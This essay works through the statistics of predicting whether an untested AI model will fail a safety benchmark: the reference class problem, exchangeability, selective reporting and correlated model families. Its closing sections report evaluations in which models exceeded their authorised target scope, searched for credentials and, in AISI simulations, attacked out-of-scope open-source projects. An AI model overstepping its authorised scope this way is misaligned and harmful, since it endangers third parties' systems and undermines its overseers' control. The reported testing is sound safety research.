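With only 30 models, other starting beliefs can move the answer a long way in either direction. An evaluator might begin with a 50% belief that no model in the class fails and spread the rest evenly over all failure frequencies. After 30 clean models, that evaluator's probability that the next one fails is about 0.1%. A second evaluator might begin by expecting half the models to fail, and give this expectation as much weight as ten test results. After the same 30 models, the second evaluator's probability is 5/40, or 12.5%, which is above the 95% upper bound.

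The next model could fail despite the 3.1% and 9.5% figures. If the class has 1,000 models and the 9.5% bound is correct, up to 95 of them could fail, and the next model could be one of those. The 3.1% is a degree of belief that already allows for this, but it applies to only one model at a time. By Laplace's method, the chance that the next ten models all pass is 31/41, so a regulator who approved ten new models based on this record would face a 24% chance that at least one fails.

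### What we already know about a named model

Laplace applied his rule of succession to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but warned that the probability is far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule applies only to people who know nothing relevant beyond the past record. Halpern's instantiation principle has the same restriction, which evaluators of AI models hardly ever satisfy.

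People assessing a model usually know who developed it, often from the name alone, as well as something about its training and how it scored on other tests. They may also know from the Gray Swan competition that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. It would be strange to give the two models the same probability of failing in a new test just because both belong to the class of large language models.

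An evaluator can still accept that P(Fail(Y) | C(Y)) = 0.1, because this is the probability given only that Y belongs to the class. A decision about Y requires the probability given *everything* known about Y. The two probabilities are equal if the additional facts are irrelevant, and line 3 of the argument ("nothing relevant sets this model apart from the others") amounts to a claim that those facts are irrelevant.

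That claim needs evidence, and a small sample provides very little. Suppose 3 of the 30 clean models came from Y's developer. Based on those three alone, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of that developer's models is 63%. The three results are consistent with the developer's models being no different from the rest, but also with more than half of them failing.

New information can also make an irrelevant fact relevant. For instance, a model's release month may seem to have no bearing on its safety until an evaluator learns that the developer changed its training data in June. Koller and Halpern (1996), in *Irrelevance and Conditioning in First-Order Probabilistic Logic*, describe a procedure for determining when independence still holds after such an update.

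If the additional facts are relevant, the evaluator can make them part of the class. The class then narrows from "large language models" to "models from this developer, trained in this way, with these scores", and the instantiation principle applies to that narrower class. But each added fact leaves fewer tested models in the class, until perhaps only Y remains, and different choices of facts can give classes with conflicting frequencies.

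## Choosing the reference class

Suppose evaluators ran a benchmark on 40 models and 4 failed. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Ten of the 40 are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and 3 of those failed. One developer made 8 of the 40, and 1 of those failed. Two of the developer's 8 models are reasoning models, including the one that failed. The developer now wants to release another reasoning model, Y, which nobody has tested on this benchmark.

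| Reference class for Y | Failed | Class frequency | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 4 of 40 | 10% | 21% |
| Reasoning models | 3 of 10 | 30% | 61% |
| The developer's models | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 47% |
| The developer's reasoning models | 1 of 2 | 50% | 97% |

Y belongs to all four classes, and all four counts are correct. The two models in the last row have the most in common with Y, but two results rule out almost nothing. The class with 40 results gives a much tighter bound, but 30 of those results come from models that aren't reasoning models. A narrower class is more relevant to Y, but it has fewer results and so gives a looser bound.

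The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century. He wrote that any single thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one.

### The narrowest class with enough data

In 1949, Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, proposed using the narrowest class that has "suitable statistics", as Bacchus and colleagues quote him. Much of the later work refines this rule.

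The answer from Reichenbach's rule depends on what counts as suitable, which the evaluator has to decide. If two results are enough, the probability that Y fails is 50%. With a minimum of ten, it is 30%, and with a minimum of twenty, it is 10%.

Without a minimum, the rule leads to a class that contains only the individual. *Reference Classes and Relational Learning* (Chiang and Poole, 2013) illustrates this with a database of students and courses. The narrowest class for predicting whether the student T. Smith will pass Math 120 is that one student taking that one course. The frequency in this class is 0 or 1 if the database already has the result, and otherwise the class has no data.

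One can also make up a narrow class that gives almost any answer. Bacchus and colleagues return to Eric, the patient with jaundice, and consider the class of "jaundiced patients without hepatitis, plus Eric". This class includes Eric by definition, is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients, and contains almost nobody with hepatitis. Similarly, Y belongs both to "models that passed, plus Y", which has 36 clean results and a 95% upper bound of 8%, and to "models that failed, plus Y", in which every tested model failed.

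The philosophers Henry Kyburg and John Pollock responded by restricting the allowed classes in ways that exclude those joined by "or". Kyburg observed that this does not remove the problem completely. Such restrictions can also exclude useful data. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which they describe as affecting babies from two populations, Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from a certain area. If a doctor knows only the combined rate for the two groups, a ban on "or" prevents the doctor from using that rate for a baby from either group.

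### A class that no further fact would divide

In 1977 the philosopher Wesley Salmon gave a different criterion. The right class is homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further wouldn't change the frequency of the outcome. The class of all 40 models doesn't look homogeneous, since 3 of the 10 reasoning models failed but only 1 of the other 30 did. Dividing the models by developer makes much less difference (failure rates of 12.5% and 9.4%). By Salmon's criterion, the class of reasoning models therefore seems the better choice.

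The criterion explains well what a good class would be, but nobody can check that a class meets it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) points out that the criterion covers every possible way of dividing the class, so no finite amount of data is enough to check them all.

Even one division is hard to judge from 40 models. If reasoning made no difference and the four failures fell at random, at least three of them would be among the ten reasoning models about 4% of the time. This is weaker evidence that reasoning matters than the 4% suggests, because evaluators could also have divided the models by size, release date, training data and many other attributes. If they had tried twenty unrelated attributes, each with a 4% chance of producing such a pattern, at least one would have done so more than half the time.

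Homogeneity may also be too strict a requirement. If the details of a model's training determine whether it fails, then a full description of the training would divide any mixed class into a group that fails and a group that passes. The only homogeneous classes would have failure rates of 0% or 100%, and an evaluator who knew which kind Y belonged to would not need a probability.

### A precise broad class or a vague narrow one

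Kyburg added a rule for cases where the narrower class has poor data. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, we know that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that no more than 99% of magpies do. For Tweety, a magpie, Reichenbach's rule gives a probability of chirping between 0 and 99%, which is useless. Kyburg's "strength rule" lets us use the range for birds instead, because it is narrower and lies entirely inside the range for magpies, so nothing we know suggests that magpies differ from other birds in this respect.

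For Y, the strength rule's choice of reference class depends on whether evaluators report lower bounds as well as upper bounds, and a reporting convention shouldn't decide which models to compare Y with. If they give only upper bounds, the range for all models is 0 to 21%. This lies inside the ranges for the other three classes, so the rule selects the class of all models. If they add lower bounds at the same confidence level, the ranges become 3.5% to 21% for all models and 8.7% to 61% for reasoning models. Neither range lies inside the other, so the rule no longer selects the class of all models.

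Thorn (2017) argues in *On the preference for more specific reference classes* that forecasters should prefer more specific classes for the sake of accuracy. If forecasters know the relevant frequencies exactly, this preference gives the best accuracy by every proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which forecasters do best by stating their true beliefs. The logarithmic score from Schulte's argument about accuracy is one such rule. Forecasting 10% for each of the 40 models scores −13.0. Forecasting 30% for the reasoning models and 3.3% for the others scores −10.5, which is better.

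But the evaluators of Y have only a sample. Dividing a sample never makes the fit to past results worse, even if the attribute is irrelevant, so a better fit doesn't show that the narrower classes will predict better.

Thorn shows that when the data on the narrow class are vague, one can often infer a precise frequency for it from the broad class. An evaluator could treat the developer's reasoning models as a typical group of models, estimate that 10% of them fail, and apply this figure to Y. The evaluator then doesn't have to choose between precision and relevance. However, this assumes that the narrow group is typical, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out. Y's developer could equally treat the group as typical of the developer's models (12.5%), and a critic could treat it as typical of reasoning models (30%).

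### When classes conflict

Preferring the narrower class doesn't help when neither class contains the other, and Bacchus and colleagues think this is typical. In their example, Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Fifteen per cent of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, and so do 9% of heavy smokers, but there are no data on people with both. Given only the cholesterol figure, Kyburg's system puts Fred's probability of heart disease at 15%. Once the figure for smokers is added, it puts the probability only somewhere between 0 and 1, which is useless.

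Bacchus and colleagues object that Fred's doctor still needs guidance. Their random-worlds method treats all possible worlds that fit the known facts as equally likely, instead of choosing a class. When one class is obviously right, the method gives that class's frequency. The class "jaundiced patients without hepatitis, plus Eric" doesn't distort the result, because the frequency of hepatitis in that class is low in almost every possible world and so gives no information about Eric.

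When two classes conflict, the method combines them. If the classes have frequencies α and β and barely overlap, the result is

probability = αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)).

The standard example is whether Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. If 80% of each group are pacifists, the formula gives 94%, because two separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. If one group is above 50% and the other below, the answer lies between the two percentages. If almost all Quakers are pacifists and almost no Republicans are, the method gives no answer until someone specifies which generalisation is stronger.

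The formula gives a strange result for Y. Combining 30% for reasoning models with 12.5% for the developer's models gives 5.8%, which is lower than either. The formula treats 50% as neutral, so it counts both figures as evidence that Y will pass. But only 10% of all the models failed, and both groups did worse than that. (Two of the developer's eight models are reasoning models, so the classes also overlap more than the formula allows.)

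The obvious correction is to include the 10%. Bacchus and colleagues mention a result by Lokendra Shastri for the case where one also knows the frequency in the whole population. It rests on the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probabilities that add the least information to what one already knows. For Y, the calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, 12.5% is 1 to 7, and 10% is 1 to 9. The combined odds are

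(3/7 × 1/7) ÷ (1/9) = 0.55,

or a probability of 36%. This is more sensible than 5.8%, since each fact about Y now raises the probability above 10%.

The 36% still depends on the default assumption that being a reasoning model and coming from this developer are unrelated, both among the models that fail and among those that pass. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, uses two drugs to show how this can go wrong. We may know what each drug does alone, but their effects can add up, cancel out or do harm when someone takes both. Devanesan concludes that if we don't know how the causes interact, there is no rational degree of belief to adopt. That seems too strict, because a regulator can't postpone every decision until someone has studied every interaction. But the regulator should know that the 36% includes a guess about how the two facts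 combine.

Random worlds also takes account of classes that an individual *might* belong to. Suppose that 90% of birds chirp, that 20% of moody magpies do, and that Tweety is a magpie whose mood we don't know. Reference-class rules typically give a 90% probability that Tweety chirps, because nobody has established that he is moody, but random worlds gives a lower figure because he might be. Similarly, if models trained on a certain dataset usually fail and Y's developer won't disclose its training data, an evaluator shouldn't ignore the possibility that Y is one of them.

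Bacchus and colleagues object more broadly that choosing a single class means ignoring everything else one knows. A puzzle that Roth and Tolbert retell for another purpose illustrates this. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only 10 paid. The attendees include 10 Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The three classes suggest probabilities of 1%, 90% and 67% that he paid, and Roth and Tolbert see no basis in the data for preferring one of them.

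Alfred must have paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but there were only ten paying visitors, so at least one of them was both a Scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. This follows only from all the counts together, so none of the three classes gives the answer on its own.

### Letting the data choose

In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed treating the choice of a reference class as an ordinary statistical problem. One of his examples was Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian smuggler arrested with heroin at JFK airport in 1991. Shonubi's sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, which nobody had measured. The prosecution estimated that total from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport, and legal scholars have debated whether that was the right class.

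Cheng's suggestion was that a court should compare the classes that the two sides put forward, using the methods statisticians use to choose between models. One of these is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2 × (number of frequencies estimated) − 2 × (logarithmic score).

A lower score is better. One term lowers the score as the fit to the data improves, and the other raises it for each extra frequency estimated. The results for the 40 models follow.

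| How the models are divided | Frequencies estimated | Score | AIC | Probability that Y fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 1 | −13.0 | 28.0 | 10% |
| Reasoning models and others | 2 | −10.5 | 25.0 | 30% |
| The developer's models and others | 2 | −13.0 | 29.9 | 12.5% |
| By both attributes | 4 | −10.0 | 28.1 | 50% |

The developer of Y would probably propose its own models as the class, and a critic would propose reasoning models. AIC favours the critic's class. It also rejects the narrowest class, because its slightly better fit doesn't justify two more estimates. Unlike Reichenbach's rule, AIC doesn't need anyone to set a minimum number of results.

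However, the choice is fragile with so few models. Suppose one of the other developers' reasoning models had passed and one of their ordinary models had failed instead. Leaving the models undivided would then have had the lower AIC (28.0 against 28.7), and the probability for Y would have been 10% instead of 30%. AIC also measures how well a set of classes is likely to predict models in general, so a division that works for most models could still be wrong for Y. And if both parties propose bad classes, comparing them only identifies the better proposal.

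Programs that learn from databases make the same kind of choice. Chiang and Poole show that many relational models, which are probabilistic models of linked individuals, amount to sets of reference classes. A typical rule in such a model is "a technically minded student passes a course with probability θ". The program sets θ to the pass rate among all student-course pairs in which the student is technically minded. It may form its classes by dividing the broadest class step by step or by merging very narrow ones. In both cases, a constraint on complexity, similar in purpose to the penalty in AIC, keeps the classes from getting too small.

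Chiang and Poole also ask whether such classes could give the right probability, even with unlimited data. They imagine that each student and each course has a hidden property, and that the chance of passing depends on both. The database contains only passes and failures. A program can predict whether a student will pass a course from the overall pass rate, the student's own record or the course's record.

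Suppose, again with invented figures, that strong students pass easy courses 90% of the time and hard ones 60%, while weak students pass them 50% and 20% of the time. If half the courses are easy, a strong student's pass rate approaches 75%, which is wrong for every course. Chiang and Poole prove that the student's record gives the right probability in all cases only if the hidden property of the courses makes no difference. The course record is right only if the students' hidden property makes no difference, and the overall rate is right only if neither property does.

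More data won't help if the database never recorded the attribute that matters. The same could be true of the 40 models. If models fail because of some feature of their training that no developer publishes, then neither "reasoning models" nor "this developer's models" would be the right class, however many models evaluators tested.

Chiang and Poole's remedy is to infer hidden groups from the results themselves. They tested this by having programs predict whether a user would rate a film highly. On an error measure where random guessing scores 1, two programs that inferred hidden groups scored 0.44 and 0.54. The best of three simple classes scored 0.73, even though Chiang and Poole picked it with hindsight. The advantage was much smaller on links between web pages. The film result is good evidence that hidden groups can beat obvious ones. But a program needs some of a user's ratings to infer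 the user's group, and an evaluator would likewise need some results from Y.

### Whether Bayesians avoid the problem

A Bayesian could argue that the reference-class problem arises only for people who think of probabilities as frequencies. If probabilities are degrees of belief, the probability that Y will fail is how strongly the evaluator believes it will.

But the evaluator still has to form that belief from the test results, so a Bayesian estimate also depends on the reference class. Laplace's rule of succession, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives 12% for all 40 models, 33% for the reasoning models, 20% for the developer's models and 50% for the developer's two reasoning models.

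The philosopher Alan Hájek made a general argument of this kind in 2007. As Devanesan summarises it, a subjective theory of probability must either allow any degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability or also require them to fit the evidence, which includes frequencies. The first option avoids the reference-class problem but offers no guidance, because someone could be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow as long as they were 1% sure that it won't. The second brings the problem back, because the theory has to specify which frequencies beliefs should fit.

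Devanesan uses this argument against Jonathan Fuller, who recommended that doctors interpret a patient's risk as a degree of belief. Fuller says one advantage of this interpretation is that it restores the role of clinical judgement. Suppose 3% of some population have a heart attack within ten years, and a patient from that population also smokes and has diabetes. Devanesan agrees with Fuller that a doctor who knew only the 3% figure should adopt it as their degree of belief. But the doctor also knows about the smoking and diabetes, and calling the answer a judgement does not explain how to reach it.

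Hájek thinks that part of the problem disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. For example, the probability that Y fails given that it is a reasoning model can differ from the probability given that it comes from this developer. These don't contradict one another, because neither is *the* probability that Y fails. But Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which probability to act on, and this is the part of the problem that matters to a regulator.

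Devanesan suggests working from causes. If doctors knew how smoking and diabetes combine to damage the heart, they could estimate the risk for a patient with both without a large class of such patients. For Y, this would mean knowing how training a model to reason affects the unwanted behaviour, and whether this developer's methods change that effect. This would be the most satisfying answer, but a table of passes and failures doesn't contain the causal information it requires. Bayesians who have only the table can still avoid choosing one class by using partial pooling, a compromise between classes discussed again below.

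### Many predictions and a single one

The choice of class matters less when there are many predictions to check. Roth and Tolbert distinguish predicting the outcome for one individual from predicting "at scale", as when a hospital uses a program to predict which of its thousands of patients will be readmitted. Two programs might match the overall readmission rate, and the rate in every group the hospital has checked, but still disagree about many individual patients. Roth and Tolbert show that the hospital can always resolve most of this disagreement if it has enough data.

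Suppose the two programs' forecasts differ by more than five percentage points for at least 5% of all patients. Program A gives the higher forecast for some of these patients and program B for the rest, so at least one of these two groups must contain 2.5% of all patients or more. Within that group, the programs' average forecasts are more than five points apart, so at least one average is more than 2.5 points from the actual readmission rate. The hospital can count the readmissions, see which program is wrong and correct it.

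The programs' disagreement supplies the missing reference class. Each correction reduces the program's average squared error by at least a fixed amount. That error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. When they do, the programs differ by more than five points for at most 5% of patients.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that this takes about 34,000 patients if the initial squared error is at most 0.1 and the hospital wants 95% confidence. (The figure is rough because it leaves out constant factors.) They don't claim to have solved the problem for individuals. The two programs could still disagree about a particular patient, or agree and both be wrong.

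A single release decision based on results from a few dozen models is much more like the single patient's case than the hospital's. One forecaster might give Y a 30% chance of failing because it is a reasoning model, and another might give it 12.5% because of its developer. To find out who is right, they would look at the developer's reasoning models, since those are the ones they disagree about. There are only two, and one failed. That result has a 42% chance if the true rate is 30% and a 22% chance if it is 12.5%, so it favours the higher forecast only slightly. It would take several dozen such models to tell reliably which forecast is right, and no developer is likely to have made that many.

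With 40 models, the formula behind the 34,000 guarantees only that two forecasters will end up within about 34 percentage points of each other for about two-thirds of the models. Forecasts of 12.5% and 30% already meet that standard, since they differ by 17.5 points.

Evaluators have plenty of trials. The Gray Swan competition includes enough attacks to check many predictions about which kinds of attack succeed against its 13 models. For a prediction about a fourteenth model, though, the relevant sample size is the number of models, which is 13.

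### Behaviour with no record

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but there is no such record for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argued that it has no usable reference class.

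This objection doesn't apply directly to behaviour that a benchmark measures. Evaluators of Y can choose from four classes, each with real results. The broadest gives a 10% chance of failing and the narrowest gives 50%. A regulator who would refuse to release a model with a 10% chance of failing doesn't need to choose between them.

The objection becomes stronger when someone uses the benchmark to estimate the harm it stands for. A test might show that 10% of models give useful answers to questions about building a biological weapon. To estimate the probability that releasing Y leads to an actual attack, an evaluator would need a different reference class, one of past releases and their consequences. A record with few or no attacks would be weak evidence about a model more capable than any released before. An evaluator who wants that probability is close to the position Narayanan and Kapoor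 describe, however many models were tested.

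## When the tested models do not represent the next one

If thirty clean models are a random draw from the class, they give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the class frequency. Applying that figure to a new model treats it as one more draw. In practice, evaluators test models that are released, popular or already worrying to them rather than a random sample, and the next model is usually newer than every model in the record. A weaker condition than random sampling, called exchangeability, is enough.

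### Exchangeability

Number the models, and let Xᵢ be 1 if model i shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator judges the models to be exchangeable if changing their order makes no difference to the probability of any pattern of results. With three models, "fail, pass, pass" must be exactly as probable as "pass, pass, fail". In general, for every number of models n and every reordering σ of the numbers from 1 to n,

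P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(Xσ(1) = x₁, …, Xσ(n) = xₙ).

Some models may still fail far more often than others, as long as a model's name and place in the order give no information about how often it fails.

Exchangeable results also need not be independent. Suppose, as Laplace did, that every failure frequency in the class is equally likely at the start. The first model then has a 1/2 chance of failing. The second model's chance of failing rises to 2/3 if the first fails and falls to 1/3 if it passes, so each result is evidence about the next. The order still makes no difference, because "fail, pass" and "pass, fail" both have a probability of 1/6.

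In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what this judgement amounts to. If an endless sequence of such results is exchangeable, there is a probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ f^k (1 − f)^(n − k) dμ(f),

where k is the number of failures among the n models. In words, the evaluator has to reason as if there were a single unknown class frequency f, and as if each model failed independently with probability f. The distribution μ describes the evaluator's beliefs about f before any tests. Laplace's rule of succession is the special case in which μ is uniform.

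The theorem holds exactly only for infinite sequences. The earlier class of ten models, of which exactly one fails, is exchangeable, but it is not a mixture of independent draws, because once the evaluator has found the failing model, the others are certain to pass. For 30 models from a class of many hundreds, a mixture of independent draws is a close approximation.

The 9.5% bound on f applies to a new model only if that model belongs to the same exchangeable sequence and so has the same f. Otherwise the new model has its own failure probability, which 30 passes by other models do not bound.

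Exchangeability even gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about f. If 30 models pass and the 31st fails, then exactly one of the 31 has failed. Each of the 31 is equally likely to be that one, so

P(the first 30 pass and the 31st fails) = 1/31 × P(exactly one of the 31 fails) ≤ 3.2%.

A regulator might test 30 models in each of many classes and approve the next model, untested, if all 30 pass. If the models in each class are exchangeable, at most 3.2% of the classes would end with the approval of a failing model. Without exchangeability, the limit no longer holds. For example, if the 30 tested models all lack some ability that the behaviour requires, and the 31st is the first to have it, 30 passes followed by a failure could be nearly certain.

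### Selection by results

Selection breaks exchangeability when a model's results affect whether it enters the record. Say that a fraction f of all the models that developers train would fail a certain test. Every model that passes enters the public record. A model that fails enters it only with probability s, because its developer may shelve it, retrain it or keep quiet about the result. The share of failures in the public record is then

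sf / (sf + 1 − f).

With f = 20% and s = 10%, the share is 2.4%, so 30 public models would all be clean 48% of the time. If the 30 were drawn at random from every model the developers trained, they would all be clean about one time in 800.

Thirty clean public models give a valid upper bound of 9.5% on the share of failures in the public record. Solving the formula for f turns this into a bound for all trained models. If failing models are half as likely as passing ones to enter the record, the bound is 17%, and if they are a tenth as likely, it is 51%. As this ratio, s, approaches zero, the bound approaches 100%. We can't estimate s from the clean record, because the evidence about s is in the models that never entered it.

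Selection does no harm if the next model has gone through the same filter. In the example, a model that has entered the public record has a 2.4% chance of failing, and the record is a fair guide to it. A regulator who sees a model straight after training should use 20% instead. (A model that its developer tested but left out of the record has certainly failed, because all the passing ones went in.)

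Developers change models in response to test results. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks. In the card, OpenAI reports that it adjusted how two new models refuse high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) got worse. Fixing such problems is a good reason to run tests, but it means that public results can describe repaired models, while the next model may not have been repaired yet.

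A developer can also test several versions of a model and report only the best result. Suppose it runs 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on 299 prompts each. Each version has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version shows no failures is 64%. A reader who sees only that version's 0 failures out of 299 would calculate the usual upper bound of 1%, and could not tell that selective reporting had raised the risk of error from 5% to 64%.

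Selection can also affect which results people see for a given model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is a useful example because several measurements are available. OpenAI's announcement called Astra its most aligned model and cited a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time.

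The system card's second comparison comes from a simulation that used more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. It adds that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

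All of these figures may be accurate, but a survey that took one headline number per model would include the 0% and omit the credential searches. It would also omit the finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, that Astra went out of scope far more often than Sol.

This one launch can't show how common selective reporting is. Selection can also make models look worse. AISI designed its test after real incidents in which models had attacked outside systems, and it reported results for three models, all from OpenAI. Models that evaluators examine because of an incident are not a random sample, and neither are models that developers choose to advertise.

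### Shared ancestry

AI models often share origins. Several developers may fine-tune the same base model, train on much the same web text, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). If an unwanted behaviour comes from what the models share, they will tend to either all have it or all lack it. So after one model has passed a test, a pass by a related model is less informative than a pass by an unrelated one.

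The clean record of 30 models could therefore contain much less information than 30 independent results would. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in each household. Suppose the models come in families of m, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two models in the same family. ρ is 0 if models in the same family are no more alike than models from different families, and 1 if they always give the same result.

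The number of failures in one family then has a variance of

m × f(1 − f) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Each of the m models contributes f(1 − f), plus ρf(1 − f) for its correlation with each of its m − 1 siblings. The expression in square brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which would be 1 if the models were independent. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective number of models, the number of independent models that would provide as much information.

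For 30 models in six families of five, with ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The effective number of models is 30/3.4, or about 9, so the formula for zero failures gives an approximate bound of 29% instead of 9.5%. If the models within each family are identical, the effective number is six and the bound is 39%.

This substitution is a heuristic. The design effect comes from the variance of an average, but the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures at all, and two sets of models can have the same variance and different probabilities of a clean record. A beta-binomial model is the principled route. It gives each family its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. The class frequency is a/(a + b), and the correlation between siblings is 1/(a + b + 1). The chance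 that all five models in a family pass is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + 4)/(a + b + 4).

The chance that all six families are clean is the chance that one family is clean, raised to the sixth power. The upper bound is the class frequency at which the chance of six clean families falls to 5%.

| Correlation between siblings (ρ) | Design effect | Effective number of models | Bound from the heuristic | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
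|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 16.7 | 16% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 29% | 23% |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 39% | 39% |

The heuristic is exact when ρ is 0 or 1 and too cautious in between. The bound also depends on the assumed beta distribution. If each family instead has a 60% chance of consisting of identical models and a 40% chance of consisting of independent ones, ρ is still 0.6 but the bound is 20%. Under either assumption, the bound is at least twice the 9.5% an evaluator would get by ignoring the families.

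An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a clean record. All 30 models gave the same result, so models from the same family agreed no more often than models from different families. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from another behaviour that some models show and others don't, then assume that the estimate also applies to the behaviour being tested. Without such an estimate, the upper bound for six families of five models could be anywhere from 9.5% to 39%.

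It also matters which family the next model comes from. Under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.6 and a class frequency of 23%, the highest that the clean record allows, a sixth sibling in a tested family would have only a 2.7% chance of failing, because its five siblings all passed. A model from a new family would have a 23% chance, so the 30 results are much weaker evidence about it.

The 9.5% bound still holds if all 30 models and the next one learned from the same web text in the same way. This shared ancestry makes their results correlated, but nothing distinguishes any one model from the rest in advance. The bound may fail when only some of the models share an ancestry, or when the next one lacks it. If the next model's developer uses a new training method, clean results from 30 models that all used the old method are mostly evidence about the old method.

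*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It covered 349 models in one set of benchmark results, from Hugging Face, and 71 in another, HELM, and also compared the errors of 20 models on a task involving résumés. On a question with four options, two models that picked their wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Two of Meta's Llama models on HELM, one apparently a version of the other that can also handle images, agreed 97% of the time.

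Models agreed more when they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. In the set of 349 models, a shared architecture was associated with an agreement rate about 7.6 percentage points higher. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. An assessor who sees that the most capable models come from different developers may therefore overestimate how independent they are.

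In an earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that wrong answers on multiple-choice tests were systematically correlated across models, and used those correlations to build a taxonomy of models.

Both studies are good evidence that language models are not independent draws, but neither provides a value of ρ for a safety test. The 97% is how often two models agreed on questions that both got wrong. For a safety benchmark, ρ would measure how strongly siblings tend to show the unwanted behaviour together. Two models could make the same chemistry mistakes after very different safety training, or different mistakes after similar safety training. Estimating ρ for an unwanted behaviour requires results from models grouped by ancestry, where some models show the behaviour and others don't.

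### Newer and more capable models

If 31 models are exchangeable in capability, each is equally likely to be the most capable, so the newest has a 1 in 31 chance of beating the other 30. Under the same assumption, the chance that it and the next four models each set a record is 1/31 × 1/32 × 1/33 × 1/34 × 1/35, or about one in 39 million. Leading developers' flagship models set records far more often than they would if models were exchangeable.

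The models' safety results could still be exchangeable if failure were unrelated to capability. That might be roughly true of, say, rude replies, but it's unlikely for behaviour that takes skill, because a model can't carry out an attack beyond its abilities. Thirty older models may have clean records because they were well behaved or because they were incapable, and a pass-or-fail count doesn't separate the two.

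AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, shows how suddenly models can gain an ability they lacked. It simulates the network of a company with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

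In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI test, which simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published that December, calls the change since then a rapid advance. Anyone who had treated the older models' failures as representative would have been badly wrong about the next model.

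Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of the result: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and an error in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These are good reasons not to conclude that the models could break into any real company, but they do much less to explain why one model failed every time and its successors never did.

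Zero Energy measures what a model can do when asked. It does not measure whether a model attacks targets that nobody authorised, which AISI examined in September 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's public release. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI models into simulated cybersecurity tests. Each task named the targets that were in scope, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers counted how often a model attacked software projects that were not part of the task.

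AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on 100 scenarios, each run five times. Other language models simulated every system that the tested model dealt with, so no real attack took place. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that block such activity, so that it could measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes.

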